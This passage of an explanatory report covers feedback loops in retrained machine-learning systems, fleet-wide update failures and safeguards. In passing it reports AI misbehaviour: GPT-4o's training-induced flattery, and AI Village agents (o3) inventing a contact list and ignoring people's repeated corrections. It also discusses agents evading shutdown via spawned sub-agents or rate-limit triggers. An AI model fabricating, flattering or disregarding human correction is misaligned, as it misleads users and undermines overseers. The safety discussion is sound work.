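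ε < γ/L

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. If that factor is 0.8, for example, 11 rounds reduce the distance to less than a tenth of its initial value.

The proof compares two models a distance d apart, whose datasets differ by at most ε·d. At the best model for the first dataset, the slope of the average loss is zero on that dataset and at most L·ε·d on the second. Because the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the best model for the second dataset is at most L·ε·d/γ away. One round of retraining therefore turns a distance of d into at most (εL/γ)·d. If one of the two models is the stable one, retraining leaves it in place and moves the other closer to it when εL/γ is less than 1.

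Each condition matters, because Perdomo and colleagues found loops that never settle when it is missing:

- If the data are too sensitive, the model can run away. Suppose the outcome is always 1 + ε × prediction and the loss is the squared error. When ε is 1, every new prediction is one higher than the last, and no stable model exists. When ε is above 1, the steps themselves get larger.
- If the loss has no curvature, the model can jump between extremes however low the sensitivity is. In their example, the loss is proportional to the outcome times the model's single weight, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A positive weight produces slightly positive outcomes, for which the best weight is −1. That produces slightly negative outcomes, for which the best weight is 1.
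- If the loss has a sharp corner, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way, and the same kind of jumping can occur.

These conditions cover worst cases, so a particular loop may settle even if it breaks one. The researchers also ran a simulation using the real records of 18,357 borrowers. A formula determined how borrowers changed three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly.

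### The loop gain of a retrained model

The theorem treats the model's influence as something that has to stay small. Moritz Hardt, one of its authors, later studied what happens when it is large. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. He assumes that

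average watch time = stable signal + β × prediction

The stable signal is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. Here β is the strength of the feedback, though Perdomo and colleagues use the same letter for smoothness.

The platform trains the next model to minimise the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction. Penalties like this are common in machine learning, where they usually keep a model from fitting noise. If the average watch time of a video is y, the best prediction a minimises (a − y)² + δa². Setting the derivative to zero gives a = y/(1 + δ), and substituting the formula for watch time gives

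next model = (stable signal + β × current model) / (1 + δ)

The stable signal is the same in every round, so each round multiplies any deviation from it by the loop gain, β/(1 + δ). Retraining settles from any starting point if the absolute value of β is below 1 + δ. The bank example has no penalty, a β of 0.4 and a stable signal of 6%.

The penalty helps because it adds curvature without making the slope of the loss more sensitive to the data. Without a penalty, squared error has equal curvature and smoothness, so Hardt's condition and the earlier theorem both give a feedback strength limit of 1.

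Suppose β is 1.2 and there is no penalty. Two copies of the platform are identical except that one starts with a prediction 1% too high. The gap between them grows by a factor of 1.2 per cycle, and after 13 cycles it is 10.7% of the original prediction. Thirteen cycles take less than three days with a new model every five hours, as at Cursor, and more than a year with a monthly release.

With a δ of 0.5, the gain falls to 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, and the gap halves about every three cycles. The short cycle is now an advantage, because the error halves in about 15 hours instead of the three months a monthly process would need.

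### Stable does not mean correct

The model with the penalty settles where the next model equals the current one, which is at

stable signal / (1 + δ − β)

With these numbers, that is 3.3 times the stable signal. A video whose quality accounts for 10 minutes of viewing gets a prediction of 33.3 minutes, and people then watch it for 50 minutes (10 + 1.2 × 33.3). The stable prediction is therefore wrong both as a measure of quality and as a forecast.

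This might not matter for ranking videos. If β is the same for every video, all the predictions are too high by the same factor, so the order is still right. Hardt's main claim is about this order (in his terms, the direction of the stable signal). The order stays right even when the model's influence is much stronger than the signal, provided the penalty is large enough.

The platform can rank videos in the wrong order if the feedback is stronger for some than for others. Suppose video A has a signal of 10 minutes and a β of 1.2, perhaps because it has an eye-catching picture that gains a lot from a prominent place. Video B has a signal of 15 minutes and a β of 0.9. With the same penalty of 0.5, A settles at 33 minutes and B at 25, so the platform permanently ranks the worse video first. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and he notes that the stable point is then no longer a simple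 rescaling of the signal.

An engineer who knew β could correct for it, for example by setting δ equal to β, which makes the model settle exactly on the stable signal. Hardt shows that β can be calculated from three successive versions of the model. Suppose that, with a penalty of 0.5, the predictions for a video are 10, 14.67 and 18.4 minutes. They rose by 4.67 and then by 3.73, a ratio of 0.8, so β is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The signal is then 1.5 × (14.67 − 0.8 × 10) = 10 minutes. This method works before retraining converges, but it needs precise averages and a world that changes only because of the model. If a school holiday begins between the second and third versions, the calculation counts its effect as feedback.

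For rankings, Hardt also analyses a method that needs no penalty. After each round, the platform rescales all its predictions together to keep their overall size constant. If 10% of what determines a click is quality and 90% is the model's own ranking, each cycle reduces the model's deviation from quality by at least about a tenth. More exactly, it multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the model and quality by 0.9 or less. A model that starts out unrelated to quality, at an angle of 90 degrees, is within 14 degrees of it after 20 cycles. The proof assumes that feedback is positive and equally strong for everything the model ranks.

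A model that recovers the stable signal perfectly may still not do what its owners want. The signal is whatever part of the outcome the model doesn't influence, and that can include people's lasting taste for sensational headlines or flattering answers. The model will then learn that taste more and more accurately as it is retrained.

### How the cycle time changes the gain

The comparison between five-hour and monthly cycles used a gain of 1.2 for both. In practice, a short cycle often has a smaller gain, because each update uses few records and moves the model only part of the way towards fitting them.

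Suppose a batch of records arrives every five hours, and training on it closes 10% of the gap between the model and the best fit to the current data. After n batches, 0.9ⁿ of the gap is left. If the company then deploys the model, the gain per deployment, with no penalty, is

β + (1 − β) × 0.9ⁿ

The table applies this to a self-fulfilling prediction with a β of 1.2 and a self-defeating one with a β of −1.2. A travel-time forecast can be self-defeating because drivers who hear that a route is quick may crowd onto it and slow it down.

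| Time between deployments | Gain, β = 1.2 | Time for a deviation to grow tenfold, β = 1.2 | Gain, β = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (1 batch) | 1.02 | 24 days | 0.78 |
| About a day (5 batches) | 1.08 | 31 days | 0.10 |
| About a week (34 batches) | 1.19 | 92 days | −1.14 |
| A month (144 batches) | 1.20 | 13 months | −1.20 |

For the self-fulfilling prediction, frequent deployment still makes the deviation grow faster, but the deviation takes 24 days to grow tenfold instead of less than three. For the self-defeating one, frequent deployment stabilizes the loop. A company that retrains on a month of traffic data overcorrects by more each time, while one that deploys a slightly adjusted forecast every day removes most of the error at once. So the number of cycles alone isn't enough to predict the effect of a faster cycle.

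In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) compared frequent and delayed deployment under the conditions of the earlier theorem. In greedy deployment, the company updates and deploys the model after every data point. In lazy deployment, it updates the model on many data points before deploying it. They proved that both methods reach the stable model if ε is below γ/L.

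With greedy deployment, the average squared distance from the stable model falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of data points. This is the usual rate for this kind of training, except that γ − εL replaces the curvature. If γ and L are both 1, raising the sensitivity ε from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces γ − εL from 0.8 to 0.1. Because the bound depends on the inverse square of γ − εL, guaranteeing the same accuracy then requires about 64 times as much data.

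With lazy deployment, the data stay the same between releases, so ordinary training can get close to the best model for them before the next release. Batches have to grow from one release to the next, or noise would keep the model from settling, but the company needs fewer releases. If the batch size grows with the square of the number of releases, reducing the average squared distance to one ten-thousandth takes on the order of 100 releases, compared with 10,000 for greedy deployment.

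In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, greedy deployment did better when the feedback was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. They also found that short waits sped up early progress, while longer waits gave better final results. The test on the phone-packing robots, which learned in a different way, partly fits this pattern. The shortest update interval did worst, but the middle one did best.

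The theory leaves out one drawback of deploying quickly. It assumes that the world responds to a new model immediately and always in the same way, so the first data point after a release already shows the model's effects. This assumption fails when complaints arrive late, like those about the warehouse's crushed goods, and the same limits on delayed correction then apply as for the gripper.

### When actions decide what gets sensed

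In the examples so far, the model changes the outcomes, but the company observes all of them. A system that decides where to collect data can go wrong even if it changes nothing in the world. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that decides where to send police patrols by learning from the crimes that earlier patrols discovered. They proved that such a system can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

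In a hypothetical city, districts A and B have equal crime, but the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Each day, one patrol goes to either district, with probability proportional to its recorded crimes. The patrol has a 50% chance of finding a crime in whichever district it visits, and each crime it finds is added to the records. On average, A gets 60% of the patrols and 60% of the new discoveries, so collecting more data this way doesn't correct the false impression that A has one and a half times as much crime as B.

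If A has slightly more crime, the result is worse. Each district's records grow at a percentage rate proportional to how often a patrol finds a crime there, so A's records always grow faster and its share of the patrols rises towards 100%. If the city always sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, A gets every patrol immediately. B's record then stays at 40, and the data can't show whether that is right.

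Residents also report crimes themselves, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the runaway effect but can't remove it. Suppose A has 60% of the city's crime. Residents report an average of 0.3 crimes a day in A and 0.2 in B, and a patrol would find 0.6 a day in A or 0.4 in B. In the long run, A gets about 69% of the patrols, which is much less than the 100% it would get without residents' reports but still more than its share of the crime.

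The researchers' remedy is to change the records before the software learns from them, so that it can learn the true crime rate. One way is to count each discovered crime as 1 divided by the chance that a patrol was there. In the city with equal crime, a discovery in A at first counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67 crimes, and one in B counts as 1/0.4, or 2.5. On average, the records of both districts then grow by 0.5 a day. After 1,000 days they stand at about 560 and 540, and the false difference has almost disappeared.

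This correction works only if every district has some chance of a patrol, because no weight can make up for a district that nobody visits. When that chance is very small, luck has a large effect on the records. If B gets a patrol on one day in 50, a single discovery there counts as 50 crimes.

Learning fleets can have the same problem, as when the warehouse robots left heavy boxes to the staff or Cursor's agent asked questions instead of editing code. In Hardt's model, collecting fewer records of some cases does no harm as long as every kind of case still appears and the company has unlimited data on each. The best prediction stays the same because a change in how often each kind of case appears doesn't affect the average outcome within that kind. This result doesn't cover a fleet with only three records of heavy boxes a month.

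### Training on a model's own output

Language models can create a more direct feedback loop, because the text they write may become training data for later models. One concern is model collapse, in which each generation learns a poorer version of what the previous one wrote. Hardt's review of the dispute cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) among those who found that repeated training on generated text can make a model degenerate, for example by losing rare material altogether. It also cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who found that the loop can remain stable if real data stay in the training set as generated text accumulates.

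Rare material can get lost when models train on other models' output. Suppose 1% of sentences use a certain idiom, and a model reproduces that share exactly. If the next model trains on only 100 of its sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the idiom. In that case the next model never uses it, and neither does any model trained on its output. With 1,000 sentences the chance is only 0.004%, but many idioms are rarer, and the risk returns with each generation. Training on fresh human text would bring the idiom back.

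Hardt works out how much a supply of fresh text helps. If a share q of each training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh, then

next deviation = q × current deviation

so the loop gain is simply q. Even if 90% of the text is generated, a deviation falls below a tenth of its original size within 22 generations. The fresh share can also shrink over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. A fresh share of one-half, then one-third, then one-quarter and so on is enough, but one-half, one-quarter, one-eighth and so on is not.

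Companies usually keep their old data, however, which slows correction. Suppose a collection of text starts at a certain size and grows by that same amount every generation, with 10% of each addition fresh. After 22 generations, a deviation in the first model is still about 76% of its original size, because the old text remains in the collection along with its errors. The deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of generations, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many generations as have already passed.

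This is consistent with the finding that keeping real data protects a model. Good human text needs little correction, and keeping it preserves its rare idioms. But if the collection starts with a systematic error, keeping everything preserves that error too. *SOP*'s robots benefit from keeping good data when they train on old demonstrations along with new experience.

The two sides of the dispute mostly describe different situations. Collapse is a danger when generated text replaces human text and each generation is trained on a limited sample. Hardt's equations assume unlimited samples, so they leave out the accidental loss of idioms. In his model, a system that trains only on its own output neither improves nor gets worse, whereas in the small calculation it gradually loses its rare material. His July 2026 paper therefore supports the view that fresh data stabilise the loop, but doesn't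 show how much fresh data a real company needs.

It also assumes that fresh text comes from a source that models don't influence. This is harder to guarantee now that people write with the help of chatbots. If human writing gradually takes on the models' patterns, the "fresh" text will contain some of the deviation it is meant to correct.

Generated data can be useful without fresh human examples if something outside the model checks it. The phone-packing robots learned from their own movements, but people labelled which attempts had succeeded. Each label added new information that a model doesn't get by copying its own output.

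### From the theorems to neural networks

Most of these guarantees don't directly cover the systems that companies retrain. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's weights. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex, because very different sets of weights can work equally well, with worse ones in between. The basic version of the theorem also assumes that the company sees all the data a model would ever produce. Their version for limited data halves the permitted sensitivity, and the number of samples it requires can grow exponentially with the number of measurements in each record. With ten measurements, halving the permitted error may take about 1,000 times as much data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed this exponential growth but still required strong convexity.

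*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids the problem by analysing a network's predictions instead of its weights. Squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the prediction, whatever model made it. The paper shows that retraining can converge under these weaker conditions on the loss. Networks can only approximate the ideal predictions, so for them the guarantee is that retraining comes close to a stable solution, and how close depends on how good the approximation is.

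In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter condition on how the data shift. They measure the shift with the chi-squared divergence, which compares how likely each particular case is before and after the change. It is infinite if the new model leads to cases that could never have occurred under the old one, whereas the earth mover's distance is small if every data point moves only a little. They prove that a condition based on the earth mover's distance isn't enough, because retraining could then jump between two models forever, even at very low sensitivity. The stricter condition can hold when a loan applicant swaps one common answer for another, but it may fail when a robot learns to open a new kind of door and ends up in rooms that no earlier version ever entered.

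The researchers tested the idea in a credit simulation, using a two-layer network with only six hidden units. Rejected applicants replaced some of their features with another person's. The results matched the theory. Each round of training was supposed to find the best possible network, which the researchers approximated by training until the loss almost stopped changing. Nobody can check that a network with a trillion weights has reached its best possible state, and a company with a five-hour cycle doesn't try to reach it.

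Hardt's equations don't require convexity in the weights either, but the main results assume that each new model exactly fits the average outcome in every kind of case. His version for training on one data point at a time covers only models that are linear in their weights, not ordinary neural networks. The theorems are also about predicting outcomes, whereas the fleets learn from rewards, corrections and selected successes. Perdomo and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can be seen as performative prediction, since a policy determines which situations arise, but they leave the convergence of such methods to future work.

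## How quickly an error reaches a whole fleet

Loop gain describes how an error changes from one retraining to the next. An error takes many retrainings to grow, but it can reach every machine in one download without growing at all, because a central server sends them all the same file.

At the rates used in the earlier model, a faulty note that starts with one agent in a group of 10,000 reaches about 20 agents after ten hours and 3,000 after 29. A server can send a faulty checkpoint to all 10,000 within minutes, so there may be no early stage in which only a few machines have the fault. The fault can also grow. If each retraining makes a deviation 1.2 times as large and every checkpoint goes to the whole fleet, every machine has the deviation from the start and gets a larger one with each update.

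### Counting harmful events

For a fault that arrives by download, a simple formula gives the expected harm:

harmful events = machines exposed × fault rate × (time to detect + time to reverse)

The fault rate is the average number of harmful events per machine per hour. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and a bad update causes one harmful event per 1,000 machine-hours. Staff recognise the problem after the fifth event and then need two hours to reverse the update. The table shows how the result depends on how many machines get the update.

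| Machines with the update | Time to fifth event | Total time | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours | 25 |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | 7 hours | 7 |
| 100 | 50 hours | 52 hours | 5.2 |

Five events occur before detection in every row, because staff wait for the fifth one however large the fleet is. Only the number of events during the reversal depends on how many machines have the update, so reducing the release from 10,000 machines to 1,000 prevents far more harm than reducing it from 1,000 to 100. With the smallest release, the company may also have to wait longer to detect the error, since a one-day trial on 100 machines has only about a 10% chance of producing five events.

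The numbers change a lot when harm shows up late. If each event took a week to appear in the records, as with the warehouse's crushed goods, the full release would cause about 1,700 events and the release to 100 machines would cause about 22.

The best-documented cases are ordinary software faults rather than errors learned in training, but the faulty files went out through the same kind of central channel that a learning fleet uses for new weights.

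### A faulty file on eight million computers

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, makes a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The program's sensor runs in the core of the operating system, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released one such file for Windows at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. Computers that loaded it crashed, restarted, loaded it again and crashed again.

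The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, more than 8 million Windows systems had gone into this loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. That is an average of over 100,000 a minute. Computers that were switched off during that time were unaffected, as were those running macOS or Linux, which don't use that file.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule, introduced earlier that year, that had 21 inputs when the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the early rules and the rules used in testing accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the new rules on 19 July required a particular value. The sensor tried to read the 21st input from beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking new files before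 release was written as if the sensor supplied all 21 inputs, so it approved the file.

Computers that still worked could download a replacement for the faulty file, but those that kept crashing often couldn't stay on long enough. Some managed it after several restarts, while on many others a person had to start Windows in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that just over 97% of the usual number of sensors were online by the evening of 24 July, California time, and about 99% five days later. Reaching 97% took nearly six days, about a hundred times as long as withdrawing the file.

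The "time to reverse" in the formula therefore has to run until the machines work again, even if the bad version stopped going out much earlier. When every machine fails as soon as it loads the file, the fault rate hardly matters, and the harm depends on how many machines load it and how long each takes to recover.

### A file rebuilt every five minutes

Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or an automated program (a bot). The model needs a file that lists the characteristics, or features, it should consider. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network to react quickly to new kinds of bots.

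On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's access permissions made the query behind the file return some entries more than once. The file doubled in size and exceeded the 200-feature limit of the software that read it, which made the software fail. Cloudflare (2025) dates the first significant failures to 11:20 UTC. Within minutes, ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors networks from outside, saw many services that depend on Cloudflare returning errors.

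Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, one part at a time, but this gave no protection because the entire network received the file each time the query ran. The file was bad only when the query used a part with the new permissions, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. This pattern confused the engineers, who at first suspected an attack. Eventually every part had the new permissions and every file was bad.

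Because the file came from Cloudflare's own systems, the software also checked it less strictly than it should have. Cloudflare later said it would check such files as strictly as material from users.

Engineers first had to stop the automatic rebuilding, because a new bad file could otherwise have replaced their correction five minutes later. They then put an older, working file into the distribution queue and restarted the affected software. The working file went out through the same channel that had spread the bad one so quickly, but finding the cause had taken most of the previous three hours. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all systems were working by 17:06.

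If a fleet with a fast learning loop returns to an earlier checkpoint while the shared learner keeps training on the same bad data, the next update can bring the error back.

When the newer version of Cloudflare's software crashed, an older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots turned real people away. This failure was less obvious than an error page and might have taken longer to notice on its own.

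### A rollback that spread the fault

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that began on one of its servers. The firm's order router, which ran on eight servers, received customers' orders to buy or sell shares and sent smaller orders to the market until it had filled them. The servers still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years before, and a later code change had left that function unable to tell when an order was complete.

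In late July, Knight installed new code on the servers. The code reused the signal that had once switched on the old function. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new kind of order correctly, but the eighth switched on the old function and kept sending orders that the customers no longer needed.

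Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

When staff tried to reverse the change, they spread the fault to the rest of the router. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which left those servers with the old function too. The same signal then switched it on there.

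Rolling back to an earlier version is safe only if that version can handle current inputs. Knight's old code caused no trouble in July because nothing was sending it the signal. Shutting down the router also couldn't cancel the trades. According to the SEC's summary, Knight had acquired several billion dollars in unwanted positions, and it was left with the loss.

### Robotaxis and school buses

A fault in a road vehicle usually shows up less often than one that crashes a computer, because it matters only in certain situations. In the United States, for example, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped for such buses but drove on too early.

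*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's recall filing published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains the cause. The cars were designed not to obstruct certain vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a bus as being in the bus's way and needing to move.

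The cars already had the rule about not obstructing buses, and it had not caused this behaviour before. CrowdStrike's miscount, Cloudflare's size limit and Knight's old function were also there before the change that triggered them. A test of the update alone can easily miss a problem that arises only when the update is combined with something already in the system.

The first known event was on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo sent out a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing no more than 56 days after that event. All 3,067 affected vehicles had the new software by the time the company filed the recall on 10 December. A recall of this kind doesn't require the cars to go to a workshop. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

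When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October, it estimated that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would have driven 16 million miles in eight weeks, with one citation for every 1.3 million miles. The real rate of incidents was probably higher, because citations include only those that somebody caught, but test driving can still easily miss a problem this rare.

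Sending the repair out in stages also had a drawback, because cars still waiting for it kept the fault. At least one of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, when the rollout was under way. In the worked example, the update might be harmless and remove an old fault that causes one event per 1,000 machine-hours. Trying it on 100 machines for 52 hours would then leave the other 9,900 to have about 500 avoidable events. Releasing every update slowly therefore also delays the correction of existing errors.

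### Did the first fix work?

In early December, Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, saying it believed its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district had already counted five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about the updates. Some of those cars may not have had the correction yet, because the rollout lasted until 17 November.

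In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the company's fix for school bus safety violations had been adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

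The update didn't end the problem, though it may have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after the fix was probably much longer, so most incidents could have happened then even if they had become rarer. NHTSA has not yet determined the causes.

The software correction didn't address the cause of at least one later incident. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

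### Later recalls

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. Two of them concerned freeways.

| Problem | First event described | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 20 April | Limits on where and when the cars drove, the same day |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April | Freeway restrictions, then an update from 16 to 29 June |
| Police hand signals | 8 May | An update from mid-September to 6 November |
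| Closed freeway lanes | October | No freeway driving, with a software remedy unfinished on 20 November |

The response to the flooded road was by far the fastest. One empty car slowed for deep water but didn't stop. That same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep all 3,791 cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report 16 days later. A company can keep its cars away from a hazard much sooner than it can teach them to handle it, provided it can tell where the hazard will occur. The restrictions may not have been enough, since CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

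The construction-zone recall shows a weakness of the exposure formula, which gives only an average. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events over about five weeks, or roughly one every three days. But five happened in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Cars with the same software came to closed roads on the same day and made similar mistakes. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made changes after the Phoenix events. The larger group of events then followed in the Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

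The June update was supposed to help the cars recognise construction zones and prioritise them over other freeway hazards. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filings on the car site AutoSpies, lists eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, citing repeated entries into active construction zones despite the earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide. It said the new recall involved "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, so the June update may have fixed some causes and missed others.

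*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls filed that month covered 4,488 driverless vehicles, 46% more than the school-bus recall less than a year earlier. If each car drives as much as before, a fault that occurs at the same rate per car now causes 46% more events in the same time.

The hand-signal recall followed a collision. A robotaxi stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Then passing vehicles briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove forward into another vehicle. The correction reached the last cars six months later. In a text editor, going back to an earlier version can sometimes restore nearly everything that a bad update damaged, but in a car it restores only the software and can't undo a crash.

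All the cars in these recalls could still start and connect to Waymo's servers, so they could receive the repairs remotely. A robot whose control program crashed at every start would be in the same position as the computers disabled by CrowdStrike's update, and someone might have to repair it in person, possibly in the middle of a road.

### Has a learned error spread through a physical fleet?

To show that a learned error spread through a fleet, a record would have to establish that training produced the error and that an update carried it to machines in the field. None of the robotaxi filings establishes that training produced the error. The school-bus recall comes closest, because the problem began when Waymo changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users, and developers often train networks to make such predictions. But the filing doesn't state whether the new method was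 learned. The correction changed how the cars weighed staying still against getting out of the way, so the predictions may have been wrong, or the cars may have used them badly.

Laboratory evidence is clearer. When only four of AgiBot's phone-packing robots trained together, their shared policy got worse, and they were downloading new weights as they worked. The only damage was badly packed phones at one site, and the researchers measured it with tests designed to detect it.

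In software, GPT-4o's flattery is a documented case of a fault that came from training and reached a very large number of users through a central update. Cars and robots can receive a faulty update in the same way. The public record of these recalls doesn't show how often training introduces a fault that passes a physical fleet's tests, because a company can describe what its cars did wrong, and even correct it, without saying whether an engineer wrote the faulty behaviour or a network learned it.

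## Ways to slow, check and reverse the loop

Most safeguards work the same way whether an engineer wrote the fault or a network learned it. A company can place them at any stage of the loop: the machine's actions, the pool of records, the learner or the release of each update. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually a slower loop or less data, and each misses some kinds of fault.

### Limits on actions

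The simplest safeguard is a cap on speed or force, which a separate controller enforces regardless of the policy's output. An arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the top speed cuts the maximum collision energy to a quarter. A bad checkpoint can't remove the cap if the learner can't change it. The cap makes the robots work more slowly, and it doesn't prevent harm that doesn't depend on speed or force, such as packing the wrong medicine.

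A cap can also hide a fault. Suppose each new checkpoint of the warehouse policy commands slightly more grip force than the last. Once the commanded force reaches the cap, all the robots grip equally hard, and the applied forces no longer show that the policy is getting worse. Engineers can detect this by counting how often the cap reduces the commanded force. The records also need to include the movement the arm actually made, because otherwise the learner trains on actions that never happened.

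For software agents, Reid and colleagues propose hard limits on how fast each agent acts, how much it consumes in total and how often it uses its tools. Where many agents draw on a shared resource, they suggest tiered automatic responses that first slow the agents and pause the whole system only if necessary. The five-second trading halt in 2010 was a pause of this kind. Reid and colleagues also suggest keeping the exact triggers secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Thresholds are hard to set because a low one interrupts harmless busy periods and a high one reacts too late.

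Stopping an agent may also leave other agents running if it launched them to do parts of its job, so the shutdown signal has to reach them too. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving every agent a time limit, so that any the signal misses will eventually stop on their own.

### Stopping without the cloud

A robot whose policy runs in a data centre can lose its connection at any moment, so it needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on the network. One common design is a timer on the robot. If no valid reply arrives before the timer runs out, a local controller stops the robot.

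The time limit is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and reacting quickly. In the 96-robot run, slightly under 1% of replies took more than a second. If every robot requested a reply about every 1.25 seconds and abandoned its attempt after waiting one second, the fleet could abandon up to 46 attempts a minute, nearly twice the 24 or so it normally finished. A limit of several seconds would avoid most of these false alarms on a bench, but it would be far too long for a car in traffic. A car therefore needs to be able to drive, or at least pull over, using only its onboard computers.

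Stopping isn't always safe either. In the San Francisco blackout, stopped robotaxis got in the way of fire engines. If every car has the same trigger for stopping, one regional event can stop them all at once.

Another option is to have a person approve risky actions, but the blackout also showed what happens when people get more requests than they can handle. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. They also recommend planting known errors among the real cases. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about a quarter of similar real ones. The test doesn't measure how well they would handle kinds of errors that weren't planted.

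### Tracing and filtering pooled experience

When many machines pool their records, engineers can use taint tracing to track where each record came from. Software labels every piece of data with its origin and copies the label to anything derived from it. If a camera turns out to be faulty, engineers can then find all the records it affected.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A label would have shown that an agent had made the file without any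 source, but the other agents would still have had to pay attention to it.

Labels are less useful once training has finished. A network's weights blend the effects of all its records, so engineers can't use a label to find which weights to repair. They have to go back to a checkpoint from before the first bad record and retrain without the affected data. If the camera had been faulty for three weeks, the learner would have to repeat three weeks of training, and the company would need to have kept the good records from that time.

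Filtering out suspicious records before training takes much less work than correcting the model afterward, but the most valuable records are often unusual too. Suppose a pool of 10,000 records contains 100 corrupted ones and 10 that show real emergencies. A filter that discards the 200 strangest records may remove all of the corrupted ones and all of the emergencies. Filters can also leave gaps in the training data. When Cursor discarded broken tool calls, its model began to produce more of them.

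### Averages that resist a few bad contributors

In some fleets, each machine trains on its own data and sends the server a proposed change to the model's weights instead of the data itself. If the server averages these proposals, one bad contributor can have a lot of influence. If nine robots propose raising a weight by 0.1 and a faulty one proposes raising it by 10, the average is 1.09, while the median is still 0.1.

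Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, proposed a method called Krum, which compares whole sets of weight changes. With n contributors, of which at most f are bad, the server gives each proposal a score:

score = sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

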